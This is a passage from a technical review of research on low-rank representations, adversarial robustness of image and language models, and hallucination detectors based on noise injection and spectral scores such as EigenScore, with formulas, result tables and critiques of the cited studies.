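Other results from the same experiments suggest that the benefit came from the penalty's effect on training, not from low rank alone. The ordinary network's last activations had an effective rank of about 10, yet its accuracy still collapsed under attack. Sanyal and colleagues also built a network with an explicit low-rank layer in the same position, which limited the rank just as the penalty did. It was no more robust than the ordinary network, whereas attacks needed about twice as much noise to make the penalised network misclassify half of the images. Projecting the activations of an already trained network onto fewer directions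 did not help either.

The penalty also helped against random noise, though unevenly. With Gaussian noise on 40% of the pixels, it raised accuracy from 57.7% to 75.1% in ResNet-18 and from 69.7% to 75.1% in ResNet-50. With noise on every pixel, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 11.3% to 13.0%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The r/d argument does not predict these numbers, because the noise is added to the pixels and is no longer evenly spread when it reaches the penalised layer.

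Langenberg and colleagues worked on the weights instead of the activations. They attacked one small network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and another trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). By changing each pixel by at most 0.05, PGD and two other gradient attacks flipped nearly all of the ordinary networks' correct answers. Penalties that favour sparse and low-rank weights substantially reduced the share of flipped answers, according to the paper's curves, but training on attacked images reduced it more.

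The effects of sparsity and rank are hard to separate in these experiments because the sparsity penalty alone also lowered the rank of the first weight matrix. The clothing classifier gives better evidence about rank, because Langenberg and colleagues kept its sparsity penalty fixed while strengthening the low-rank penalty. Robustness improved further, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.2% to 84.0%.

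A failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, therefore used randomised smoothing, a method that provides a guarantee. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. With high probability, no perturbation shorter than

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

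can change this answer. Here σ is the noise level, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. More noise increases the radius as long as the classifier can still recognise the image.

Low-rank representations allow more noise per dimension for the same total amount. Awasthi and colleagues projected each colour channel, which has 1,024 pixels, onto its 200 strongest principal components and added noise only within those. Noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√r in r dimensions and σ√n in all n, so σ can be √(n/r) times as large, or 2.3 times here, for the same length. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers that were provably correct on at least 35% of images for perturbations within a radius of 1.0, theirs classified about 65% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method.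 The earlier method did better at very small radii, because the projection discards some detail.

This guarantee does hold against an adversary, but only for perturbations whose total length is within a given radius. Converting this into a limit per coordinate means dividing the radius by a factor between √r and √n that depends on the projection. Awasthi and colleagues searched for a favourable projection of CIFAR-10 images, expressed as spatial frequencies, and reduced the factor to 30.2, compared with 55.4 without a projection.

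### A spectrum that decays as 1/n

In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) found a case where using more directions made networks more robust, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank were what made them robust. They took the idea from neuroscience, where Stringer and colleagues had recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that the nth covariance eigenvalue of the neurons' activity fell roughly as 1/n.

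Theory gives a reason to expect this rate to be useful. Stringer and colleagues proved that if the inputs vary in D dimensions, the eigenvalues of a smooth representation must fall faster than n^(−1−2/D), which is close to 1/n when D is large. With slower decay, tiny changes to the input can cause abrupt changes in the representation. Very fast decay leaves few directions for telling inputs apart. The theory concerns infinitely many neurons, so Nassar and colleagues tested the idea in finite networks by adding a penalty that pushed the eigenvalues from the tenth onwards towards a 1/n curve.

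In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, trained on MNIST, the penalty clearly improved accuracy under both 40-step PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method. The paper reports accuracy as curves averaged over three training runs. The more robust network needed far more dimensions than the ordinary one to hold 90% of the variance. An exact 1/n spectrum over 2,000 dimensions has a participation ratio of about 41 and an effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, of about 280.

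Results for deeper networks were mixed. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, imposing the 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer did not improve robustness, but imposing it on all three layers did. In a convolutional network, imposing it on the last layer was enough. Forcing the middle layer of the fully connected network to have a flat spectrum made the network less robust, and correcting the last layer's spectrum did not fix this. The spectrum of a single layer is therefore a poor guide to the robustness of the whole network.

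A competing method penalised the network's sensitivity directly, by keeping the gradient of its error with respect to the input small. It protected better against both attacks than the 1/n penalty did, and the resulting networks did not have a 1/n spectrum. Nassar and colleagues conclude that a network can be robust without a 1/n spectrum.

### Attacks on text

Of these image defences, low-rank weights have the closest counterpart in text. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) compressed LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen-2.5 7B by replacing their weight matrices with low-rank approximations. They measured how much accuracy dropped from ordinary sentences to altered versions in the AdvGLUE++ dataset, which swap or misspell words but largely keep the meaning. The tasks were judging sentiment, recognising duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Compression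 generally made this drop in accuracy smaller.

This agrees with Langenberg and colleagues' result, but measuring robustness by the drop in score can favor a worse model. A compressed model that falls from 75% to 55% under attack drops less than a model that falls from 90% to 60%, although it is worse on both sets. The altered sentences also came from an existing dataset, not from an attack on the compressed models. Sanyal and colleagues' networks show how much the source of an attack can matter. Low-rank weights also do not guarantee low-rank hidden states, because the residual stream keeps directions that a layer's output lacks.

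The activation penalty, the certified radius and the imposed 1/n spectrum do not appear to have been tested comparably in language models. Certificates are especially hard to transfer because text has no equivalent of a slight change in an image's brightness. Replacing one word greatly changes the input embedding at that position.

Researchers have instead studied how existing models react to damaged text. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 passages of encyclopedia text in six ways and gave them to four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. They measured prediction loss and output divergence, the share of the generated text that changes. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2 with 30% of the text altered. Its loss on unaltered text was 3.92.

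| Alteration | Loss | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 7.21 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 7.19 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 8.57 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 7.38 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 5.43 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 6.02 | 0.39 |

Chan and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's hidden states from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Unlike effective rank, this is a local measure. A curve that winds through a hundred directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a high effective rank. At higher rates of alteration, random characters and typos lowered the intrinsic dimension in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens raised it the most. All of these alterations badly disrupted the model, so a rise in intrinsic dimension is not a reliable sign of disruption.

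The study also compared random token swaps with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to find replacements that increase the loss, at the same token positions. HotFlip did more damage in all six models. With up to 5% of tokens changed, it raised the smallest GPT-2's loss by 1.46, compared with 0.89 for random swaps, and output divergence was 0.25 compared with 0.18. At 30%, HotFlip also raised the intrinsic dimension more than random swaps did.

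The difference between random and chosen damage therefore appears in text as well as images. At 5%, HotFlip raised the loss only about 1.6 times as much as random swaps, far less than the factors of 10 or 64 from the theory of linear classifiers. But a random token is already a large change with its own meaning, unlike noise spread evenly over all directions. Chan and colleagues also did not vary the rank of the hidden states, so their results do not show whether low rank makes a language model more robust.

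### Disturbing hidden states directly

Adding noise to a hidden state is closer to the r/d argument, because hidden states, unlike words, can change by any amount. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early example in GPT-2-XL. Researchers add steering vectors to hidden states to change a model's tone. Adding a random vector as long as a typical steering vector had no visible effect on the kind of text the model wrote, but adding one ten times as long did.

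Low rank alone does not explain this tolerance. A linear projection shrinks the effect of any noise by a fixed factor, so doubling the noise doubles the effect. Language models instead show plateaus, where the output barely changes until the noise reaches a certain size and then changes quickly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found these plateaus by moving gradually from one prompt's hidden state to another's after the first layer. Untrained models did not have them, and the plateaus' boundaries became sharper with training and model size. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers move disturbed hidden states back towards regions that produce coherent text.

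In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether models treat some directions specially. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, they rotated the last token's hidden state at an early layer towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the plateau ended. Some directions represented a concept, such as the average difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home" over many such pairs. Others were principal components, the directions in which hidden states vary most.

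They compared each pair of directions with mixtures of the two, and summarised the result in an exponent p. If p is 2, only the overall size of a disturbance matters, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each direction. If p is higher, the model reacts more strongly to the pure directions than to their mixtures. Concept directions gave about 2.3, so an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% larger than either one alone to end the plateau. Principal components, the directions that dominate a rank measure, gave about 2, the same as random directions, although the model may still be more sensitive to them overall.

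Random directions change a model's output less than other directions in some experiments, but not in all. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee replaced a hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds hidden states from a small number of learned directions. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random vector at the same distance from the original state did. In the steering experiment, however, a vector for anger changed fewer output tokens than a random one.

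### How layers pass disturbances on

The r/d argument depends on how many directions the later layers respond to, which is a property of their Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in its input into the change in its output. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of a small early change on the final hidden state.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed these matrices for three language models on 1,000 encyclopedia passages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the product of all layers had an effective rank of 6.7, based on squared singular values, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. In OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the product's effective rank from about 326 to about 42, so most of the concentration is learned.

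These figures also limit how evenly sensitivity can be spread across directions. For a random disturbance, the average squared movement of the final hidden state is Σσᵢ²/d times the disturbance's squared length, and for the worst disturbance the factor is σ₁². The ratio of the random to the worst case is therefore the stable rank divided by d. An effective rank r computed from squared singular values is never below the stable rank, so the worst-case squared movement is at least d/r times the random average.

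| Model | Directions | Effective rank of all layers | Movement in the worst case, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6.7 | at least 25 times |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 5.9 | at least 21 times |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 4,096 | 42 | at least 10 times |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 4,096 | 326 | at least 3.5 times |

A low-rank Jacobian makes a random disturbance much less effective than the worst one, but the worst one can still have a large effect. The low rank in these models arises partly because the early layers greatly amplify a few directions. If an adversary found one of these directions, the layers would amplify a disturbance along it too.

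Fernando and Guitchounts describe the result as a limit on how many independent features can pass from the input to the output, but this claim goes further than their method allows. They ran each layer on one token at a time, so the matrices leave out any effect a disturbance has through other tokens. The matrices also describe only very small changes, and the plateaus show that the response to larger ones is far from proportional.

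### How far the final hidden state can move

The last step from hidden state to prediction is simple enough for an exact formula. Let wᵢ be the tokens' output embeddings, the rows of the matrix that turns the final hidden state h into logits, and let oᵢ be the resulting probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the token constraint bound as

δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²),

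where μ is the average of the embeddings weighted by their probabilities and ε is the permitted change in the list of probabilities. The square root is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To a first approximation, no movement of h shorter than δ changes the probabilities by more than ε.

If there are two possible tokens, with embeddings a distance D apart and probability p for the likelier one, the square root is √2·p(1 − p)·D. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes δ about nine times as large. The bound applies to movement in any direction. For random movement in d = 4,096 dimensions, the average squared change is the squared Frobenius norm divided by d, so the typical change reaches ε only at a distance of 64δ.

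The bound does not strictly determine when the top token will change. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1, but two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 can swap probabilities with a change of only 0.28. A model that spreads its probability over many tokens can also have a large δ, because no single probability moves much. On 309 varied prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, δ correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens and at −0.40 with the top token's lead. δ rose with that lead only on prompts chosen for high confidence, where the correlation was 0.62.

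A stable prediction can also be wrong. For one school mathematics problem, the model answered correctly with a δ of 8.2. Liu and colleagues then tried seven changes to the prompt, and all seven led to wrong answers with a higher δ. Adding the clarification "7 days" to the question raised δ to 47, and δ reached about 49,000 for one version without worked examples. Liu and colleagues also report averages, which they call illustrative, for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With the original prompts, δ averaged 772 on questions the model answered with 90% accuracy and 1,983 on questions it answered with 40% accuracy.

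## Detecting hallucination by disturbing the model

Some detectors assume that an answer the model knows will stay the same under a small disturbance, while an invented one will change. Suppose a model scores a known answer 5 points above the runner-up and a guess 0.2 points above. Noise that shifts this lead with a standard deviation of 0.5 would change the guess in about 34% of trials and the known answer almost never. But this calculation depends only on the size of the lead, so a false answer with a 5-point lead would be just as stable.

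Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, state the hypothesis explicitly. They divide inputs into a stable region where the model answers correctly, a stable region where it consistently declines to answer, and an unstable boundary where most hallucinations arise. This scheme does not account for false answers that are stable.

Their experiments don't test the scheme directly. They trained a probe on labelled examples and found that its average confidence fell smoothly, from 0.69 to 0.48 for Llama-3-8B, as they disturbed the input more. But the training loss penalised any rise in confidence under disturbance, so it imposed this decline. Removing the disturbed examples from training lowered the score for Llama-3-8B by about 4 points out of 100 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and changed the scores for three other models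 by less than 1 point.

### Noise in the upper layers

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) added noise to the activations of the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) in roughly the top third of the model's layers, without training anything. For each of ten answers to a question, they drew a new vector with entries uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum α, and added that same vector at every selected layer and every token.

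Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations has roughly the same effect as changing its bias terms, the constants that the layer adds to its result. Each noise vector therefore produces a slightly different model, which generates one complete answer. The reasoning is Bayesian. A finite training set is compatible with many settings of the weights, so if nearby settings give different answers, the training data did not determine the answer. Liu and colleagues treat all settings within the chosen range as equally plausible, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would weight each setting by how well it explains the training data.

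Because the noise is never negative, much of it is the same in every sample. Each entry has a mean of α/2 and a variance of α²/12, so the constant mean accounts for three quarters of the noise's expected energy and the varying part for the rest. Only the varying part can make the ten answers disagree. Noise centred on zero has the same varying part and gave nearly the same result in Llama-3.2-3B on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. The AUROC was 0.723 with centred noise, 0.728 with positive noise and 0.707 without noise.

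The score is the answer entropy,

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of samples that give answer j. If three samples answer a problem with 3, 3 and 4, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3 and the entropy is 0.64. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.3. For mathematics problems, only the final number counts, so two different chains of reasoning can agree. For free-text answers, the researchers first grouped those with similar meanings.

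Their case study used Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with α = 0.07 in layers 20 to 32. They counted a question as hallucinated if the most common of the ten answers was wrong. With noise as the only source of randomness, hallucinated questions tended to have higher entropy, as the hypothesis predicts. Combining noise with ordinary random sampling raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761. The noise did not reduce accuracy, which went from 23.6% to 24.1%.

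Noise also adds information about uncertainty that ordinary sampling does not provide. Across questions, the entropy from noise and the entropy from ordinary sampling had a correlation of 0.58, so they often differed on which questions were uncertain. Making ordinary sampling more random stopped helping beyond a certain point, but adding noise at that point still raised the AUROC.

The table gives the AUROC without and with noise for six models.

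| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

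The average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on CSQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise has more effect on GSM8K and CSQA because the model reasons through several steps on those datasets, and uncertainty accumulates.

The method still needs some labels, because the researchers chose α on validation data for each model and dataset, and it ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. When they used one relative noise level for all three datasets in Llama-3.2-3B, the gain on GSM8K fell from 0.062 to 0.034. The choice of upper layers seems unimportant. On CSQA, the AUROC was 0.700 with noise in the lower layers, 0.697 in the middle layers and 0.691 in the upper layers, compared with 0.676 without noise. The paper attributes this test to Llama-2-7B, but the scores without noise and with upper-layer noise match those of Llama-2-13B in the table.

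### A disturbing sentence after the answer

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, assume the opposite, that truthful answers move more. They argue that a disturbance can greatly reduce a model's confidence in a truthful answer, because that confidence starts high, but can only slightly reduce its confidence in a hallucinated answer, where it starts low. They disturb the model by placing a piece of text, called a noise prompt, after an answer it has already written.

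The model writes the first version of the noise prompt, following an instruction to produce one short stylistic sentence that fits the question and answer without changing the answer's meaning. A small trained network then adjusts the sentence's token embeddings for each question and answer, so the final noise prompt need not correspond to real words. A fixed question about whether the proposed answer is true or false follows the noise prompt.

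The researchers run the model with and without the noise prompt and record the last token's hidden state at a middle layer each time. A second trained network, the encoder, converts these hidden states into vectors z and z̃, and the score is

shift = 1 − cos(z, z̃).

The method treats a large shift as a sign that the answer is truthful. Training uses 100 question–answer pairs from each dataset. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled each pair by comparing the answer with reference answers. The loss for a truthful pair is max(0, cos(z, z̃) − 0.3), which pushes the cosine below 0.3, and the loss for a hallucinated pair is max(0, 0.7 − cos(z, z̃)), which pushes it above 0.7.

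On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.754 over four datasets, compared with 0.717 for a linear probe. Its advantage shrank with more labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.734 to the probe's 0.687 with 100 labels, and 0.772 to 0.767 with 512.

These results are weak evidence on whether truthful answers naturally move more, because the loss trains the networks to make them do so. Without the encoder, the average AUROC fell to 0.658, and the noise prompt still depended on the labels. Luo and colleagues also report that reversing the training objective lowered the AUROC to 0.676, which they take as support for their assumption. However, they swapped the thresholds 0.3 and 0.7, which weakens the loss as printed but does not reverse it. The swapped loss still pushes truthful pairs towards lower cosines and hallucinated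 pairs towards higher ones, but it does not penalise either kind for cosines between 0.3 and 0.7.

The two methods can both work despite their opposite assumptions because noise injection measures whether the answer changes, while *Shaking to Reveal* measures how far a hidden state turns after the answer is complete. A hidden state can turn a long way without changing which answer scores highest.

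Even a trained probe does not always detect hallucination well from a shift in hidden states. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a probe trained on how hidden states change when researchers corrupt a response, for example by swapping names or altering numbers. With Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored 0.710 on TruthfulQA but only 0.571 on RAGTruth, whose responses are based on supplied documents.

### Repeated additions to the context

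In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) disturbed models by adding text to their context. For questions from TruthfulQA, they added one snippet in each of 15 rounds, so the context kept growing. In one series the snippets were relevant but contained some subtle errors, and in the other they were irrelevant or misleading. After each round, the researchers measured how far the last token's final-layer hidden state hₜ had drifted from h₀, the state without added context, using 1 − cos(hₜ, h₀).

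They conclude that drift and hallucination grow together and level off after five to seven rounds. The published numbers support this only in part. In Llama3-8B with relevant snippets, drift rose from 0.193 in round 1 to 0.239 in round 3, then fell to 0.212 by round 15. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with irrelevant snippets, drift fell from 0.139 to 0.063 between rounds 1 and 9, while the hallucination rate rose from 0.90 to 1.00.

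The reported hallucination rates are doubtful. They were already between 0.78 and 0.96 after the first snippet, partly because the labelling rule flags any answer that mentions a name or number missing from the reference answers, even if the addition is true. The rates for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are also identical in every listed round from round 7 onwards, which is hard to explain for two different models.

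The paper also describes a threshold at which attention "locks" and hallucinations become hard to correct. The threshold is a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.69 between the attention patterns with and without added context. But this divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, so the supposed threshold is just its maximum value. The added text also gives the model new tokens to attend to, which raises the divergence whether or not the answer is true.

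Wei and colleagues compared rounds rather than comparing the drift of correct answers with that of wrong ones, so this design would not test the stability hypothesis even if its numbers were reliable. A model that uses its context properly should also drift when the context changes.

### Errors the model holds firmly

A misconception that the model absorbed from many training texts should be stable even though it is false. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), a study of models that repeatedly process their own output, describes the problem: "a locked-in hallucination is a stable hallucination".

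*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of correct and wrong answers. Tong, Bai and colleagues asked a model to choose between two scientists, neutralised one keyword by replacing its embedding with an average one, and measured how far the model's preference between the candidates moved. The average movement was 0.500 for 612 correct answers and 0.453 for 454 wrong ones. Correct answers moved slightly more for every type of keyword tested, such as awards or education. Neutralising a keyword removes evidence, so it is a harsher disturbance than adding a little noise, but the result contradicts any simple rule that wrong answers move more.

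The pattern of movement was more useful than its size. Tong and colleagues removed an influential keyword and then measured the effect of each remaining keyword. If a misleading keyword had caused the error, the correct answer often replaced the wrong one once that keyword was removed. A classifier trained on these patterns reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions where separate checks had shown that the model knew the relevant facts, and 0.794 on the full set.

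They also sorted errors by type, using separate knowledge checks and repeated answers. On TriviaQA, 47.6% of errors came from wrong knowledge and 2.4% from unstable inference, in which small changes can alter the answer. On GSM8K, the shares were 7.2% and 20.0%. The sorting rules differed between datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the much larger gain from noise injection on GSM8K.

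These shares suggest a limit for any detector that relies on movement alone. Suppose a share s of wrong answers are exactly as stable as correct ones, and the detector separates all the others perfectly. It then orders the stable errors no better than chance, so

AUROC = (1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2.

The limit is 0.76 for s = 0.476 and 0.96 for s = 0.072. Three of the six models in the noise experiments exceeded 0.76 on TriviaQA, so their wrong knowledge must be rarer than s = 0.476 implies or not quite as stable as their correct knowledge. All six fell well short of 0.96 on GSM8K, so something other than firm misconceptions must limit the method there.

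Liu and colleagues did not test noise injection on TruthfulQA, where misconceptions should matter most. Luo and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a score based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning, on both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. Across two models and three ways of labelling answers, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64 on TruthfulQA and between 0.68 and 0.79 on TriviaQA. Stable errors are also common elsewhere. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that 36% of wrong answers stayed wrong however the question was reworded. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 68.4% of high-confidence errors in instruction-tuned models repeated the same false answer under resampling.

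### Rank and sensitivity together

Low-rank hidden states could indicate a correct answer if they make a model more tolerant of noise, as the r/d argument suggests, and if answers that withstand noise are more likely to be correct. None of these studies measured both the rank of a model's hidden states and its sensitivity to disturbance on the same questions.

The noise experiments came closest to testing whether low rank makes some answers more stable. Liu and colleagues found that adding noise raised the AUROC of EigenScore, the log-determinant score for sampled answers, from 0.777 to 0.782 on TriviaQA. This was the smallest gain among the five scores they tried. But EigenScore does not measure the rank of the hidden states through which the noise passed, so the experiment cannot show whether rank affected stability.

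The proposed link from low rank through robustness to truth remains untested. A direct test would measure the effective rank of each question's token matrix before adding noise, then check whether the model keeps its answers to low-rank questions more often and whether those answers are more often true. It would also have to control for text length.

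## Spectral scores computed over several sampled answers

The best-known spectral detectors assume that a model's sampled answers to a question vary more when it has not learned the answer. They therefore measure how widely the columns of a sample matrix spread. They do not rely on any link between low rank and robustness.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compute their EigenScore in five steps:

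1. Sample K = 10 answers to the question. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, is 0.5.
2. Take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer.
3. Subtract from each of these ten vectors the average of its own entries.
4. Form the 10 × 10 matrix of dot products between the vectors, and add α = 0.001 to each entry on the diagonal.
5. Average the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues λᵢ:

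EigenScore = (1/K) Σ ln λᵢ.

Suppose we skip step 3 and have three vectors of length 1. If the vectors are identical, every dot product is 1 and the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0. Adding α gives 3.001, 0.001 and 0.001, so the score, which is the average of their logarithms, is −4.24. If the vectors are perpendicular, all three eigenvalues are 1.001 after adding α, and the score is almost 0. A higher score means more varied answers, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of hallucination.

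The constant α sets a floor of ln 0.001, or −6.91, for each logarithm. Two answers with the same text have the same last-token hidden state, because the same input always produces the same hidden states. Repeated answers therefore add no new direction, and their eigenvalues stay at the floor. In nearly all of the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the number of eigenvalues above the floor equals the number of different wordings. For example, LLaMA-7B gave seven different wordings in ten answers when asked where the body absorbs iron, and seven eigenvalues were above the floor.

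### Centring, length and logarithms

Chen and colleagues call the matrix in step 4 a covariance matrix, but a covariance calculation would subtract the average of the ten vectors. Their formula instead subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. This removes only the vector's component along one fixed direction, out of 4,096 in a 7-billion-parameter model, so the direction that all ten answers share still produces one large eigenvalue. The subtraction also makes the score depend on the coordinate axes, so rotating the space would change the result slightly.

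Like any log-determinant, the score also depends on the vectors' length. Singular values reported by Wang and colleagues imply that the last-token vectors are about 24 long in Llama-2-7B and 360 long in Mistral-7B. Making all vectors 15 times longer adds 5.4 to the logarithm of each eigenvalue that is above the floor. The EigenScore then rises by 0.54 for ten identical answers and by 5.4 for ten unrelated ones. Lengths should vary much less within one model, but a threshold tuned on one model may not work for another.

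The base of the logarithm also varies. In the examples from *INSIDE*, ten identical answers score −2.63, which matches the printed eigenvalues only with base-10 logarithms; natural logarithms would give −6.05. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*, from the LM-Polygraph library of uncertainty measures, follows the published formula with natural logarithms. On that scale, the threshold of −1.74 that Chen and colleagues use for their examples becomes −4.0. Left at −1.74, it would flag none of the printed examples, since even the most varied set of answers would score only −2.4.

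### Does EigenScore measure differential entropy?

Chen and colleagues justify the logarithms by stating that EigenScore represents the differential entropy of the answers' vectors. Differential entropy extends entropy to continuous quantities. For a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with covariance matrix C, it is

H = ½ ln det C + (d/2)(ln 2π + 1),

so the log-determinant does determine the entropy if the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution and C is known.

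Ten vectors are far too few to determine C. Most eigenvalues of their sample covariance matrix are zero, so without α the log-determinant is minus infinity. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) handles the same problem with low-rank data by using a different definition of entropy, restricted to the subspace that the data occupy. Adding α makes the log-determinant finite, but its value then depends mostly on α. In the full matrix, the 4,086 directions not spanned by the ten vectors would contribute 4,086 × ln 0.001, or about −28,000. EigenScore avoids this term by using the 10 × 10 matrix. The term is the same for every question, so omitting it does not change the order of the scores, but the remaining number is not an estimate of the entropy.

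Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013) proved in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, which Chen and colleagues cite, that no method can estimate the log-determinant consistently when there are more dimensions than samples. This holds even for a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction, where that variance is the only unknown. In d dimensions, the log-determinant is then d times the logarithm of the variance, so any small error in that logarithm is multiplied by d. With ten samples in 4,096 dimensions, the natural estimate has a typical error of about 30. By comparison, one additional wording among ten answers changes the sum of EigenScore's logarithms by about 5 in a typical printed example.

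A detector only has to rank questions, so EigenScore can work without estimating entropy. The log-determinant still grows as the answers' vectors spread apart.

### Feature clipping

A model that gives the same false answer ten times gets the lowest possible spread. Chen and colleagues try to catch such errors by limiting extreme values in the model's hidden states during generation. They found many such values in the penultimate layer and suspected that these make the model overconfident. They store the hidden states of 3,000 recent tokens in a memory bank and, for each entry of the hidden state, set limits that cut off the top and bottom 0.2% of values. They then replace any value beyond a limit with that limit.

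Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.012 on two datasets each for LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B, and the effect depended on how the limits were set. For LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the AUROC was 0.759 without clipping and 0.765 with limits from the memory bank. It fell to 0.753 with limits computed in advance from a batch of inputs, and to 0.748 with limits computed from the current input alone.

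Clipping makes sampled answers more varied, much as noise injection does, and this helps only if false answers become more varied than true ones. The three examples in *INSIDE* do not show that:

- LLaMA-7B answered "freddie mercury" ten times when asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky". The singer was Clare Torry. With clipping, one of the ten answers changed to "claire torry", but the score rose only to −2.38, and the detector still missed the error.
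- The model answered "California" every time when asked for the top five wine-producing states. With clipping it also named Washington, New York and Michigan, and the detector flagged the question. The reference answer is "Washington", but California produces more wine than any other American state.
- Asked who you are in *Assassin's Creed 4*, the model always answered "Edward Kenway", who is the game's main character. The reference answer is "third-person perspective", so the original answer counts as a hallucination. Clipping added Connor, Ezio and Alexander Hamilton, and the detector flagged the question.

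In the second and third examples, clipping earned credit for making the model waver on a reasonable answer.

### EigenScore's results

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore with clipping on three models and four question sets. CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage that contains the answer, while Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA require the model to answer from what it learned in training. The table gives AUROC, counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeds 0.5. Perplexity is computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Lexical similarity is the average ROUGE-L overlap between pairs of sampled answers and uses no hidden states.

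| Model and score | CoQA | SQuAD | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity | 0.683 | 0.600 | 0.747 | 0.836 |
| LLaMA-7B, lexical similarity | 0.778 | 0.764 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| LLaMA-7B, EigenScore | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.771 | 0.829 |
| LLaMA-13B, perplexity | 0.662 | 0.617 | 0.734 | 0.845 |
| LLaMA-13B, lexical similarity | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.843 |
| LLaMA-13B, EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.781 | 0.830 |
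| OPT-6.7B, perplexity | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 0.820 |
| OPT-6.7B, lexical similarity | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.743 | 0.797 |
| OPT-6.7B, EigenScore | 0.775 | 0.808 | 0.772 | 0.804 |

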